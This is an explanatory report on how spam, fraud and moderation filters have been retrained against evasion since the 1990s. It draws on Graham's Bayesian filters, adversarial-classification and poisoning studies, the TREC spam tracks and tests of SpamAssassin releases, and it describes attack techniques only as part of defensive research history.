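# Spam, fraud and content-moderation filters: three decades of retraining against evasion

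## How filters are kept up to date, and four possible outcomes

A spam filter is a program that decides which incoming emails go to the inbox and which to the junk folder. Banks run similar programs on card payments to stop purchases made with stolen card details, and social networks run them on posts and new accounts to stop fake profiles, harassment and hate speech. People profit from getting past these filters, and when they are blocked they try something else. Operators therefore keep collecting examples of what recently got through and updating the filters to stop them. Email providers have done this since the 1990s.

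Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes the early contest between spammers and filters as it looked in the early 2000s. Spam at first had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and a mail program could discard it by searching for those words. Once filters also searched the message body for words like "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or broke words up with invisible formatting codes. Filter writers then removed the stray punctuation before searching and counted its presence as a further sign of spam. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, spammers began putting their text inside attached images in 2005. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, spammers added random noise to defeat it, and researchers moved on to classifiers that judged the appearance of the image itself.

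This history fits two explanations. Either each fix closes off a trick for good and spammers are slowly running out of tricks, or each fix works only for a while and the filter is no nearer to being finished than it was in 1998. Settling which is right requires careful measurement, because anecdotes about particular tricks fit both.

### Counting a filter's errors

Most filters today are classifiers. People label many past items, for instance as spam or legitimate mail, and a learning procedure uses these examples to produce a formula that scores new items. The filter blocks any item that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. A false negative, or miss, is abuse that the filter lets through, and a false positive is legitimate activity that it blocks. The catch rate, which researchers usually call recall, is the share of all abuse that the filter stops.

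Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, sometimes by much more. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tested a naive Bayes filter, a simple type that counts words, on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. When they set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at ten times the penalty for missing spam, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. At a thousand times the penalty, it missed 165 and blocked 1. The catch rate fell from about 80% to about 66%, while only one more legitimate message got through. Many operators would accept a similar tradeoff. Fawcett cites Ken Schneider of the filtering company BrightMail, who argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose, since users then have to go through the junk folder themselves. A catch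 rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a filter that blocked everything would catch all spam.

The catch rate also doesn't show how much spam reaches users. If a provider handles a million messages a day, half of them spam, and its filter catches 99.9% of the spam, 500 spam messages get through each day. If spammers then send four times as much and the catch rate stays the same, 2,000 get through. To keep the number at 500, the provider would have to raise the catch rate to 99.975%.

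Prevalence, the abusive share of what users see, does reflect the change. In the example it rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, if legitimate mail stays the same and all of it arrives. Social networks measure prevalence by views instead of posts, so one missed post with a large audience can count for more than a thousand that nobody opens.

Real volumes do swing like this. In one user's mail, logged over a month, Fawcett found that spam made up 32% to 90% of messages, depending on the day.

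Operators also seldom know how many items their filter missed. A miss is an item that the filter classified as legitimate, so somebody else has to notice it. If users in the example report only 100 of the 500 misses, the provider will calculate a catch rate of 99.98%, which is too high. The calculated rate will rise further if users merely get tired of reporting.

### The patching loop

The patching loop is the cycle of deploying a filter, collecting its errors, labelling them, updating the filter and deploying it again. The steps differ a good deal in cost and in how easily an opponent can interfere with them.

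Collection relies on several sources. Users report spam with a button or through a complaints service such as SpamCop, whose records Fawcett used. Filtering companies also set up spam traps, which are addresses that belong to nobody, and advertise them where spammers will find them, so nearly everything that arrives there is spam. Biggio and Roli describe the general form, the honeypot, which is an online service made vulnerable on purpose to attract new attacks. A bank learns of many missed frauds when a cardholder disputes a charge, which may be weeks after the purchase. Researchers outside the companies have to find other sources. For *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 76,577 distinct spam text messages from Twitter and Weibo posts in which victims had complained about them.

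Labelling means deciding what each collected item really was. User reports come already labelled, but the labels can be mistaken or malicious. Giving a filter misleading training data is called poisoning, and Li and colleagues tested a version in which the attacker reports spam messages containing a pattern that also occurs in an organisation's legitimate messages. With 1% of the spam examples poisoned, the resulting filter blocked up to 54% of the targeted legitimate messages, while its overall accuracy fell by only 1.58%, a drop that an operator could easily overlook. Expert labels are safer but expensive. For malware (malicious software), *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) names labelling cost as the main obstacle to keeping detectors current, because specialists must take a program apart by hand or run it at length in an isolated environment.

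Operators therefore label only a selection of cases, and that selection can miss new patterns. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studies software that identifies types of device from their network traffic. The researchers used a detector to pick out unusual cases for labelling, then retrained the software on them. Labelling 2.66% of the cases restored much of the lost performance, but the detector poorly detected a new pattern that appeared at the end of July, and the errors continued into the next test period.

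The update may be a new rule, a new feature (a measurable property of the item, such as the amount of stray punctuation) or a fresh round of training. Retraining can start again from all the data collected so far, or adjust the existing classifier using only the new examples. The second way is quicker, but a classifier adjusted to this month's abuse may get worse at catching last year's. *SEED* (2026) treats this as a practical concern in malware detection, where old families of malware fade and then return, so defences against them have to be kept.

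Someone should then check the new version's decisions before and after it goes into service. Biggio and Roli give this job to human experts.

How quickly a provider responds to a new trick matters as much as how good the patch is. Suppose spammers find a new trick once a month and the provider needs three days to notice it and retrain the filter. The filter is then vulnerable to the newest trick about a tenth of the time. Cutting the three days to one would reduce the misses by two thirds, but would not make the filter more resistant to the next trick. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes shortening this delay as the whole aim of reactive security, the practice of repairing a system after an attack.

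### Why a filter goes out of date

Concept drift is any change over time in the data that a classifier must judge, and much of it has nothing to do with filters. Fawcett found that the word "christmas" surged in spam at the end of 2002, as it presumably does every year. In April 2003 a wave of spam advertised playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted", and soon afterwards the words unique to that campaign had little predictive value.

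Adversarial drift is the part that opponents cause by reacting to the classifier itself. *Trident* (2026) relates a plain case: malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services, read the verdicts, and revise until no scanner raises an alarm. What they finally release depends on what the scanners could detect. Dalvi and colleagues had already made the general point in 2004. Methods for tracking concept drift allow the data to change, they wrote, but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, add that in adversarial drift only the malicious items change, and that the change counts only if it makes the deployed classifier worse. (The terms are not uniform. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream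 Mining* (2020) uses "adversarial concept drift" for poisoned training data, which is a different thing.)

Two of the 2004 experiments show how much the distinction between ordinary drift and deliberate evasion matters. To imitate drift, Dalvi and colleagues trained their filter on the linguistics mailing list and tested it on an unrelated collection of emails, whose legitimate messages concerned conferences and jobs. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on that second collection. To test evasion, they returned to the mailing list and let a simulated spammer add up to 20 well-chosen words to each spam message. The filter missed all 481 spam messages at every penalty setting. This is a worst case, because the simulated spammer knew the filter's every parameter, which a real one would not.

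Updating more often should reduce the lag behind ordinary drift, such as changes in news and holidays, because that drift does not depend on the filter. Spammers, however, respond to each update. Sethi and Kantardzic describe an extreme case in which attackers learn enough about legitimate activity to copy it exactly in every feature the classifier uses. Retraining on those features is then useless because they no longer separate the two classes, and somebody has to find new features by hand.

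### Waiting for attacks or simulating them

The patching loop is reactive. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, illustrate it with a spammer who discovers that "cheap" counts against him and writes "che4p". The designer then retrains the filter, and "che4p" becomes a spam word too. They recommend a proactive defence, in which the designer works out what an attacker could do, simulates those attacks, adds countermeasures and repeats the exercise, all before deployment. They claim only that simulation should delay each step of the race, because the attacker needs more time and skill to find the next weakness, and that the filter should then last longer with less supervision.

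This worked very well in the 2004 experiments. When Dalvi and colleagues built a filter that took the word-adding spammer into account, misses dropped from 481 back to 93 and the false positives disappeared. However, the filter had been given the spammer's exact costs and strategy. Biggio and Roli object to this whole line of work because real attackers do not follow fixed rules and may have different goals from those the designer assumed. Training on simulated attacks also tends to reduce performance somewhat on ordinary items, and training on unrealistic ones distorts what the classifier learns, as *SoK* (2023) notes for network intrusion detection.

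Reacting to attacks can work nearly as well as planning for them. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) models a defender who divides a fixed budget among the possible routes into a system. In each round the attacker sees the allocation and picks a route. The defender learns of a route only when the attacker uses it, and then shifts budget towards it. The attacker's return is the payoff divided by the cost of attacking. For any ε above zero, if the game lasts long enough, this return is at most 1 + ε times what it would be against the best fixed defence a fully informed planner could have chosen. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/ε.

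The result requires that no single attack be catastrophic and that the defender can move the budget without penalty. Spam easily meets the first condition, since one missed advertisement does little harm. But the theorem compares the reactive defender with a fixed plan, and the model assumes that extra spending raises the attacker's cost without ever closing a route entirely. The defender learns, and the attacker's return settles at a level set by the budget, but the attacks never end in this model.

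### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Repeated patching could have four outcomes. Error could fall to zero. It could fall to an error floor, a level above zero that further updating does not reduce, and remain there with little work. It could stay roughly level only because the work continues, which is called keeping pace. Or it could rise despite the work. The first two outcomes count as convergence, and they are the only cases in which the fixes add up to something like a finished system.

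One would expect a floor if some abuse is identical to legitimate activity on every available feature, so that no threshold can separate them. A floor also somewhat resembles what theorists of retraining call a stable point, a model that would not change if retrained on the data its own deployment produces.

Suppose a provider's filter missed 0.1% of spam ten years ago and misses 0.1% today. Those error rates are equally compatible with a floor and with keeping pace, but two other kinds of evidence can distinguish them. One is a comparison between the maintained classifier, which the operator has updated throughout, and a frozen classifier, left unchanged after a given date and tested on later data. The other is a record of the effort spent on maintaining the filter.

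| Outcome | Error of the maintained classifier | Error of a version frozen late in the record | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Falls to zero and stays | Stays near zero | Dwindles |
| Floor | Levels off above zero | Stays near the same level | Dwindles |
| Keeping pace | Roughly level | Rises | Continues |
| Losing ground | Rises | Rises, normally faster | Continues or grows |

It matters when a filter is frozen, since an early version may decay fast simply because it was crude. If patches add up to a lasting improvement, versions frozen later should decay more slowly, so the best evidence would be a series of versions frozen in different years.

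Li and colleagues made one comparison of this kind. They trained a classifier on a standard collection of text messages released in 2012. It caught 99.03% of spam at first, but under 80% of the spam that victims had posted between 2018 and 2023. A classifier trained on those newer messages together with older public collections caught 99.53%. The 2012 data was therefore not enough to keep catching later spam at the same rate, though some of the drop may be due to differences between the collections rather than the passing of time. The 2012 collection held only 747 spam messages, all in English, while the newer one came from a different source and was in many languages.

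Malware researchers routinely include a frozen baseline in their tests. *TESSERACT* (2018) scores a detector first without retraining, to show how fast its performance decays, and then with retraining. It warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time, so the fourth outcome is a real possibility.

Effort is the hardest of the three to measure. It can be gauged by the money spent on analysts' labels or by the number of retrainings, and these can diverge. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009), a study of spam blogs, describes a group of classifiers that could detect its own likely decline and retrain without manual intervention, which significantly cut the number of retrainings. A filter that needs less human work but just as much fresh data would still be keeping pace. In one simulation, Dalvi and colleagues had an automated spammer and filter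 take turns for many rounds, and the two never settled. The spammer added words that became signs of spam after the filter retrained, so he dropped them, then used them again once they looked innocent. The filter's performance alternated between two values.

Whether a filter is keeping up can also depend on the measure. The provider whose spam doubled twice was keeping pace if judged by its catch rate but losing ground if judged by prevalence. When a filter deteriorates, its operator can keep the catch rate up by lowering the threshold, but false positives then rise. Error may also fall because abusers have left. Image spam declined after peaking in 2006 and 2007, but Biggio and colleagues call the cause debatable. The new classifiers may have helped, and images also took longer to make and more bandwidth to send than plain text.

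## Word-statistics spam filters and how spammers answered them

In the late 1990s many email programs let users write their own rules against junk mail, such as discarding any message containing "Free Money". Sahami, Dumais and colleagues objected in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998) that writing such rules takes skill, and that the rules need constant adjustment because junk mail changes. A rule also gives only a yes or a no, but a filter needs a probability so that it can block only messages that are very probably junk and avoid losing legitimate mail.

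The researchers calculated the probability that a message was junk with a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word occurs in past junk and in past legitimate mail. They added about 35 phrases to the words, such as "only $", and about 20 other features, most of which they had thought up in one short meeting. These included the hour of arrival, since most junk came at night, and whether the sender's address ended in .edu, since almost no junk came from universities. The filter used the 500 most informative features and blocked a message only if the probability of junk exceeded 99.9%.

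"A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail" (1998) describes a filter trained on 1,538 messages and tested on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk. With phrases and other features, such as the sender's domain, it caught 98.3% and blocked nothing legitimate. In a more realistic trial, a filter trained on 2,593 messages from one user's past year was applied to everything that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages, or 80%, and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was spam that someone had forwarded to the user, and the other two were news stories about hype in the search-engine business.

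Users of a word-statistics filter no longer write rules, but they have to keep sorting their mail into spam and legitimate messages so that the program can recount the words in each.

### Graham's filter and the arithmetic behind it

Word-statistics filters became popular after Paul Graham published the essay *A Plan for Spam* in August 2002. Graham had spent about six months writing rules by hand. Searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages. He then counted the words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages and found signs of spam he had not thought of. For example, "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good an indicator as any pornographic term.

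The filter first gives each word a spam probability. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, a sequel published that December, uses the example of "cash", appearing in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones. Those are rates of 0.2 and 0.006, so the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. When a message arrives, the filter picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction, and combines them:

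P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)]

Graham's filter treated a message as spam if P was above 0.9. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if spam and legitimate mail are equally common and if words occur independently of one another within each kind of mail. The second assumption is false because words such as "money" and "back" tend to appear together, so the method is called naive. Sahami and colleagues did not believe that their own classifier's probabilities were accurate either, but they found the 99.9% threshold reasonable in practice.

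Suppose a filter scores a message on three words, whose spam probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The product of these probabilities is 0.144, and the product of their complements is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, so the score is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.016) = 0.90. If the sender leaves the sales pitch unchanged but adds two words with a probability of 0.2 each, the products become 0.00576 and 0.01024, and the score drops to 0.36.

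The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. A word at 0.9 is nine times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, a word at 0.8 is four times as common, and a word at 0.2 is a quarter as common. Multiplying 9 × 4 × ¼ gives odds of nine to one, or 0.90. Two more words at 0.2 would each divide the odds by four, leaving nine to sixteen, or 0.36. Graham considered it a great strength that innocent words count as much as guilty ones, because a legitimate email containing the word "sex" still gets through. Spammers can use the same property by adding innocent words to their messages.

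Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. By December he gave a catch rate of 99.7% for his own filter and 99.8% for CRM114, a program by Bill Yerazunis. *Better Bayesian Filtering* compared Graham's results with those of a 1998 academic filter by Pantel and Lin, which caught 92% of spam and blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham found the gap alarming. His filter was trained and tested on his own mail, which was how he thought everyone should filter, but this makes his figures a poor guide to how the program would do on other people's mail.

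### The forecasts of 2002 and 2004

Graham began the August essay by saying he thought it was "possible to stop spam". He did not assume that his current error rates would last. He wrote that most earlier techniques had worked like pesticides that only breed a resistant strain. He was more hopeful about word statistics because the counts change as the spam changes, and because a spammer would have to make his messages look like each recipient's ordinary mail to get past the filter. In December he wrote that the new filters "may make spam go away", and that if they did not, people would at least see less of it.

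Graham argued that imperfect filters could make spammers give up, because spammers' income depends on how many people respond. If filters stop 95% of spam, income falls by a factor of 20, and if they stop 99.5%, by a factor of 200. One spammer had told a newspaper that he charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses by a factor of 100, that mailing would be worth only $220, which Graham doubted would cover the costs.

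He saw a weakness in relying on users to train their own filters. Perhaps 15 people in a million respond to spam, and if they are also the people who never train a filter, they will keep receiving spam and it will remain profitable. He therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to supply filters already trained on mail that all their users had sorted.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, said, "Two years from now, spam will be solved," as CBS News reported in *Gates*. Instead of word filters, he described puzzles that only a human sender could solve, computations that would be trivial for someone sending a few emails but impractical for a bulk mailer, and a charge that recipients could impose on unwanted senders. He expected the charge to win in the long run. A company spokesman was more cautious, telling Datamation in *Gates predicts death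 of spam* that spam would be down to "a very manageable level". Brightmail estimated at the time that spam was about 60% of all email, up from 58% the month before.

The two years passed without a solution. In CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, Scott Chasin of the email security firm MX Logic said any internet user could see this by opening an inbox. Palant (2006) complained in a November blog post, *What happened to the promised spam solution*, that his own spam had become worse. Spammers were sending it through botnets, networks of hijacked computers, which made checks on the sender's address nearly useless.

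Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo, who ran public comparisons of spam filters, gathered better evidence than these impressions by collecting the same people's mail at different dates. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) reports that one person's spam rose by about 50% between 2003–2004 and the winter of 2005–2006, while his legitimate mail hardly changed. Another person's spam tripled in a year. Two mailboxes are a small sample, but they show no sign of spammers giving up. Gates's forecast failed, but this is evidence against sender checks and payments, or at least their chances of adoption, more than against filters. The growth in volume is also evidence against Graham's hope that spam would stop being profitable. His weaker claim that people would see less spam could still be true, because the counts include spam that a filter would have caught.

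### Misspelling, pictures and borrowed words

Spammers were already misspelling words to get past hand-written rules. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) lists "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe". Against a filter that counts words, a new spelling works only briefly. Graham's program gave any unfamiliar word a spam probability of 0.4, so a new misspelling replaced a word that strongly indicated spam with one that counted slightly as legitimate. But once the misspelling had appeared in about five collected spam messages and no legitimate ones, its spam probability rose to 0.99. It was then worse for the spammer than the correct spelling, which sometimes appears in legitimate mail. Graham thought that spammers had a limited number of such tricks and that filter writers could close each loophole in turn.

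He thought breaking words up with spaces or punctuation worked no better, because fragments such as "ke" or "th" rarely occur in legitimate mail and so become signs of spam. He also expected that filters could identify most spam from the message headers, which record the computers an email passed through, and the web address in the advertisement.

Spammers can put their text inside a picture, which leaves a word filter very little to count. Graham considered this in December 2002 and thought it easy to handle, because the HTML codes that display a picture had spam probabilities like those of pornographic terms, and the filter could still use the headers and the link. His answer held only while pictures were rare in legitimate mail, since the formula moves the probability of these codes towards 0.5 as friends and shops send pictures too. By 2006, Palant listed randomised images among the tricks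 getting past Bayesian filters. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, also lists pictures with added noise as a disguise meant for filters, but notes that people, or filters using other techniques, can often recognise the disguise as something only spammers do.

Graham argued that the borrowed-word attack, the one in the worked example, would fail for two reasons. Random padding has no effect because neutral words such as "onion" are never among the fifteen that count. The words innocent enough to outweigh "viagra" are the names of a person's friends and the vocabulary of their work, which differ for each person and which the spammer does not know. This fits the one miss he described in detail, an advertisement containing "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", which each scored 0.01 in his mail because he wrote programs. Those words would have been neutral for most people, and their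 filters would probably have caught the advertisement.

This defence conflicts with his advice to AOL and Microsoft. If a provider trains one filter on everybody's mail, users who never correct it all share the same list of innocent words. A spammer can open an account with the provider and send himself test messages until one arrives. He can then tune his messages to reach these passive users, who Graham himself says are probably the ones who respond to spam. Researchers soon studied such attacks. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues credit Wittel and Wu with adding common words to spam in 2004, and Lowd and Meek with working out in 2005 which messages a given filter would let through.

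### Poisoning the word counts

Nelson and colleagues attacked the training of SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes builds on Graham's idea but combines the words' scores by a different formula and has a third verdict, "unsure", for doubtful messages. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for instance every week, on the mail it has received.

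In the simplest attack, the attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. The organisation correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter on them, so the filter treats thousands of ordinary words as stronger evidence of spam. Legitimate mail starts to land in the junk folder, until the user gives up on the filter and sees all the spam again. Because the labels are correct, the attacker needs no false reports, unlike in the text-message attack that Li and colleagues tested.

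With 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, 101 attack emails made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. These emails contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an online discussion system. This word list worked better than a standard dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. The attack is easy to notice, however, because attack emails making up 2% of the messages contained over six times as many words as all the other mail together.

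In a narrower attack, the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words the bid is likely to include. In tests on 20 target messages, with a mailbox of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of a target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.

The researchers tried two defences. The first trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected the message if it harmed the filter's accuracy too much. This defence identified every dictionary email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages, though they call the experiment preliminary. It could not detect the narrower attack, because that attack targets a future message that is not yet in the mailbox. The second defence adjusted the thresholds to fit the shifted scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam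 category but left almost all spam marked "unsure" when attack emails were only 1% of the mail.

Poisoning the training data would not affect a filter that was never retrained, but operators retrain because spam changes. They therefore also have to check the new examples each time before using them.

### The spammer and the filter as players in a game

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described the borrowed-word attack as a mathematical game between filter and spammer. The filter gains 1 for each correct verdict, loses 1 for each missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment, for each legitimate message it blocks. The general model also deducts from the filter's score for each feature it measures. This deduction matters in areas such as counter-terrorism, but it is close to zero for reading the words in an email. The spammer gains 20 for each spam delivered and loses something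 for each change he makes to a message. He disguises a message only if he would lose less than 20 by doing so, because a spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything.

With these payoffs, the filter should block a message when the odds of spam exceed (1 + penalty) / 2, where the penalty is the loss for blocking a legitimate message. The threshold is 5.5 to one at a penalty of 10, 50.5 to one at 100, and 500.5 to one at 1,000, which is a spam probability of about 99.8%.

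The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that will lower the filter's odds that his message is spam to the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues measure the required reduction in logarithms, so that the effects of separate changes add up instead of multiplying. Each change has a price and provides part of the reduction, and the spammer must achieve the whole reduction for the least money. In general this is as hard as the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about packing the most valuable items within a weight limit, but rounding the numbers makes it quick to solve approximately. When every added word costs the same, the spammer starts with the word that lowers the odds most, then adds the next most effective, and stops as soon as the message gets through.

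The message in the worked example has odds of nine to one of being spam, so a filter with a threshold of 5.5 blocks it. Adding one word with a spam probability of 0.2 lowers the odds to 2.25, and the filter delivers the message. With a threshold of 50.5, the filter would deliver the original message.

For each incoming message, the filter works out for which original spam messages this exact text would be the easiest disguise, and adds up the probabilities of those originals. The total replaces the ordinary estimate of how likely a spammer is to send such a message. Listing every possible original would take far too long, so the researchers proved results that narrow the search, and in practice they used a lower bound on the total.

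They tested three kinds of disguise on the linguistics mailing list, with its 481 spam messages. The results at a penalty of 10 were:

| Spammer's disguise | Ordinary filter: spam missed | Ordinary filter: legitimate blocked | Filter that expects the disguise: spam missed | Filter that expects the disguise: legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 2 | – | – |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
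| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

Replacing words with synonyms harmed the ordinary filter less than adding words did, but the prepared filter could not fully recover from it. The prepared filter still missed 164 messages, compared with 94 when the spammer did nothing. At a penalty of 1,000, it missed 229, compared with 165.

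The prepared filter produces fewer false positives because it assumes that a spammer would always disguise an easily caught message. It therefore delivers legitimate email that looks like undisguised spam. By the same rule, it would also deliver a spammer's original text, unaltered, provided a practical disguise existed. Biggio and Roli's complaint that real attackers do not follow the designer's rules thus applies to spammers who are less clever than expected as well as to those who are more clever.

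### Why the repeated game never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also tested repeated rounds, which better resemble three decades of patching, with a spammer who could only add words. In each round, the spammer trained a copy of the filter on the filter's verdicts from the previous round, found the fewest added words that would fool the copy, and sent the disguised messages. The filter then reasoned backward to work out whether each message could be disguised spam.

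The study found no equilibrium, or point at which neither the filter nor the spammer would gain by changing strategy. The filter's average payoff alternated between two values because the spammer kept dropping and re-adding padding words.

The cycle depends on each new model being trained only on the latest round, so that it stopped recognizing the old padding once spammers stopped using it. A model trained on several past rounds would presumably still have counted the old words as some evidence of spam. The spammer also looked only one step ahead, choosing what worked best against the current model without considering how the filter would change in response. Even so, the filter designed to anticipate disguise did better than an ordinary one in every round. Of the four outcomes, this is keeping pace, with regular fluctuations.

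Several assumptions limit how far the simulation applies to real spam. Each side knew the other's costs, and in the single exchange the spammer knew every parameter of the filter. Graham expected spammers to lack this knowledge, and the 481 misses show how much he was relying on that. The original training mail was free of tampering, so the simulation did not cover poisoning. The spammer could not invent new words or formats, and the filter could not add new features, although the researchers suggest that letting people add features in each round would combine human and automatic work well. They wrote that complete automation "will never be possible" and that such filters would always need regular human intervention. They left open the question of when repeated play reaches an equilibrium, which later work on retraining has partly answered.

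### What the TREC evaluations measured

By 2005 filter writers had published many error rates, each measured on different mail. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then ran a spam track for three years to compare filters on the same messages. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that the first year's track compared 53 filters from 17 organisations on 318,482 messages in four collections. Three collections were the private mail of individuals, who ran the tests themselves. The fourth was public and combined legitimate email from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, with recent spam that the organisers had altered to look as if it had been sent to the same people. Participants ran their own filters on this collection.

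Each filter received the messages in order of arrival, classified and scored each one, and then immediately got the correct answer. The track therefore tested filters under the best possible upkeep, with a simulated user who corrected every mistake at once.

The best filter on the public collection, by Andrej Bratko of the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, used data compression. Compression software shrinks a file by predicting what comes next, so if a model of past spam predicts a message well, the message is probably spam. Bratko's filter missed 1.78% of spam when it blocked 0.1% of legitimate mail, and 9.89% when it blocked only 0.01%. Graham had reported missing about 0.5% of spam while blocking under 0.03% of legitimate mail. The best filter of 2005 therefore missed at least three times as much spam at a similar rate of blocked legitimate mail, though it was tested on different people's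 mail.

Graham had credited CRM114 with catching 99.8% of spam. On the public collection, it caught 99.85% of the spam but also blocked 2.56% of the legitimate messages. When the threshold was adjusted to block only 0.1% of legitimate messages, it missed about 2.6% of the spam. Cormack concluded that the popular free filters worked well, though some earlier reports had overstated their performance and others had understated it.

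In 2006 nine groups took part and the test became more realistic. In one task the filters received the correct labels late, after several hundred messages on average, to imitate a user who reads email every few days. With a few exceptions they did worse than with immediate labels. In another task a filter could ask for the labels of only a limited number of old messages before judging new ones. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) reports that Bratko's filter remained strong, but that a filter called OSBF-Lua seemed to have a slight edge in most tests. It also reports that a team from Humboldt University in Berlin did especially well with late or scarce labels after extensive training beforehand. Twelve groups took part in 2007, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2007), and the organisers added a task with partial feedback.

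All this mail had been recorded in advance, so the spammers who wrote it had reacted to the filters of their day and could not react to the filters in the test. The track therefore measured how well a filter learns from a changing stream of mail and how much worse it does when the labels come late, but not how spammers respond to the filter, which Dalvi and colleagues had simulated. Three yearly rounds also could not show how a filter from one year would cope with the spam of many years later.

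## Six SpamAssassin releases tested on twelve years of spam

TREC ran for only three years, and outsiders cannot run a longer test on a commercial provider's filter, because providers update their filters privately and do not publish old versions. Researchers can run a longer test on SpamAssassin, a free filter that Justin Mason released in 2001, because its code is open and its developers keep past releases in a public archive. For example, a researcher can install the 2002 version and run it on spam from 2010.

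Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2,223,353 spam messages that arrived between March 1998 and February 2010. The releases were frozen in different years, which is the most important requirement for comparing frozen classifiers with maintained ones.

### How SpamAssassin scores a message

SpamAssassin applies several hundred rules to each message. Most look for a pattern in the text or headers. One rule matches "Vagira", "Viaggra" and two other misspellings of Viagra. Each rule that matches adds some number of points to the message's score, and the program treats the message as spam if the total goes above a threshold, usually 5. A naive Bayes word filter and blacklists of computers known to send spam also add points.

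Suppose a message scores 2.5 points for a misspelled drug name, 1.5 for an impossible date and 1.2 for a subject line in capitals. The total is 5.2, so the message goes to the junk folder. If the spammer corrects the date, the total falls to 3.7 and the message gets through, although two rules still match it. A spammer therefore only has to drop enough tricks to get under the threshold, and a rule can keep matching spam that the filter no longer stops.

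### Why the rule set did not grow

The developers published 25 versions between 2002 and 2010. Guerra and colleagues chose six with substantially different rules:

| Release | Date | Rules | Added since the release above | Removed since the release above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 |
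| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 |
| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 |

After the 2002 release, the developers added 1,088 rules and removed 1,268. They kept discarding rules that no longer caught much spam. This is sensible, since a rule that matches no spam can still add points to legitimate mail, but it means the filter's protection against a trick lasts only as long as the developers keep the rule for it.

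The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of whether the filter was getting better. The number of new rules is more informative, since developers would have less to write if spammers were running out of tricks. The developers added about 230 rules a year in the run-up to release 3.2.0 and about 40 a year in the run-up to 3.3.0. That could be a sign of convergence, or the developers could have been putting their effort into blacklists and other defences that this count leaves out. One slow interval is not enough to tell which.

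### How quickly each release went out of date

Guerra and colleagues first calculated how many of each release's new rules matched an average spam message in each year. For five of the six releases, the number fell after the release date. The exception was 3.3.0, which had been out for less than a year when the data ended. They conclude that spammers noticed which tactics the filter detected and used them less.

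The decline would also appear if spammers were not trying to evade SpamAssassin. Developers write rules against the spam that is common at the time, and if campaigns come and go for reasons unrelated to filtering, most of the techniques common today will be rarer in two years. Separating evasion from this ordinary turnover would require knowing how fast techniques fade when no filter has a rule for them, and the study does not include that comparison. The decline shows that a frozen filter goes out of date, but not how much of the change in spam is due to evasion.

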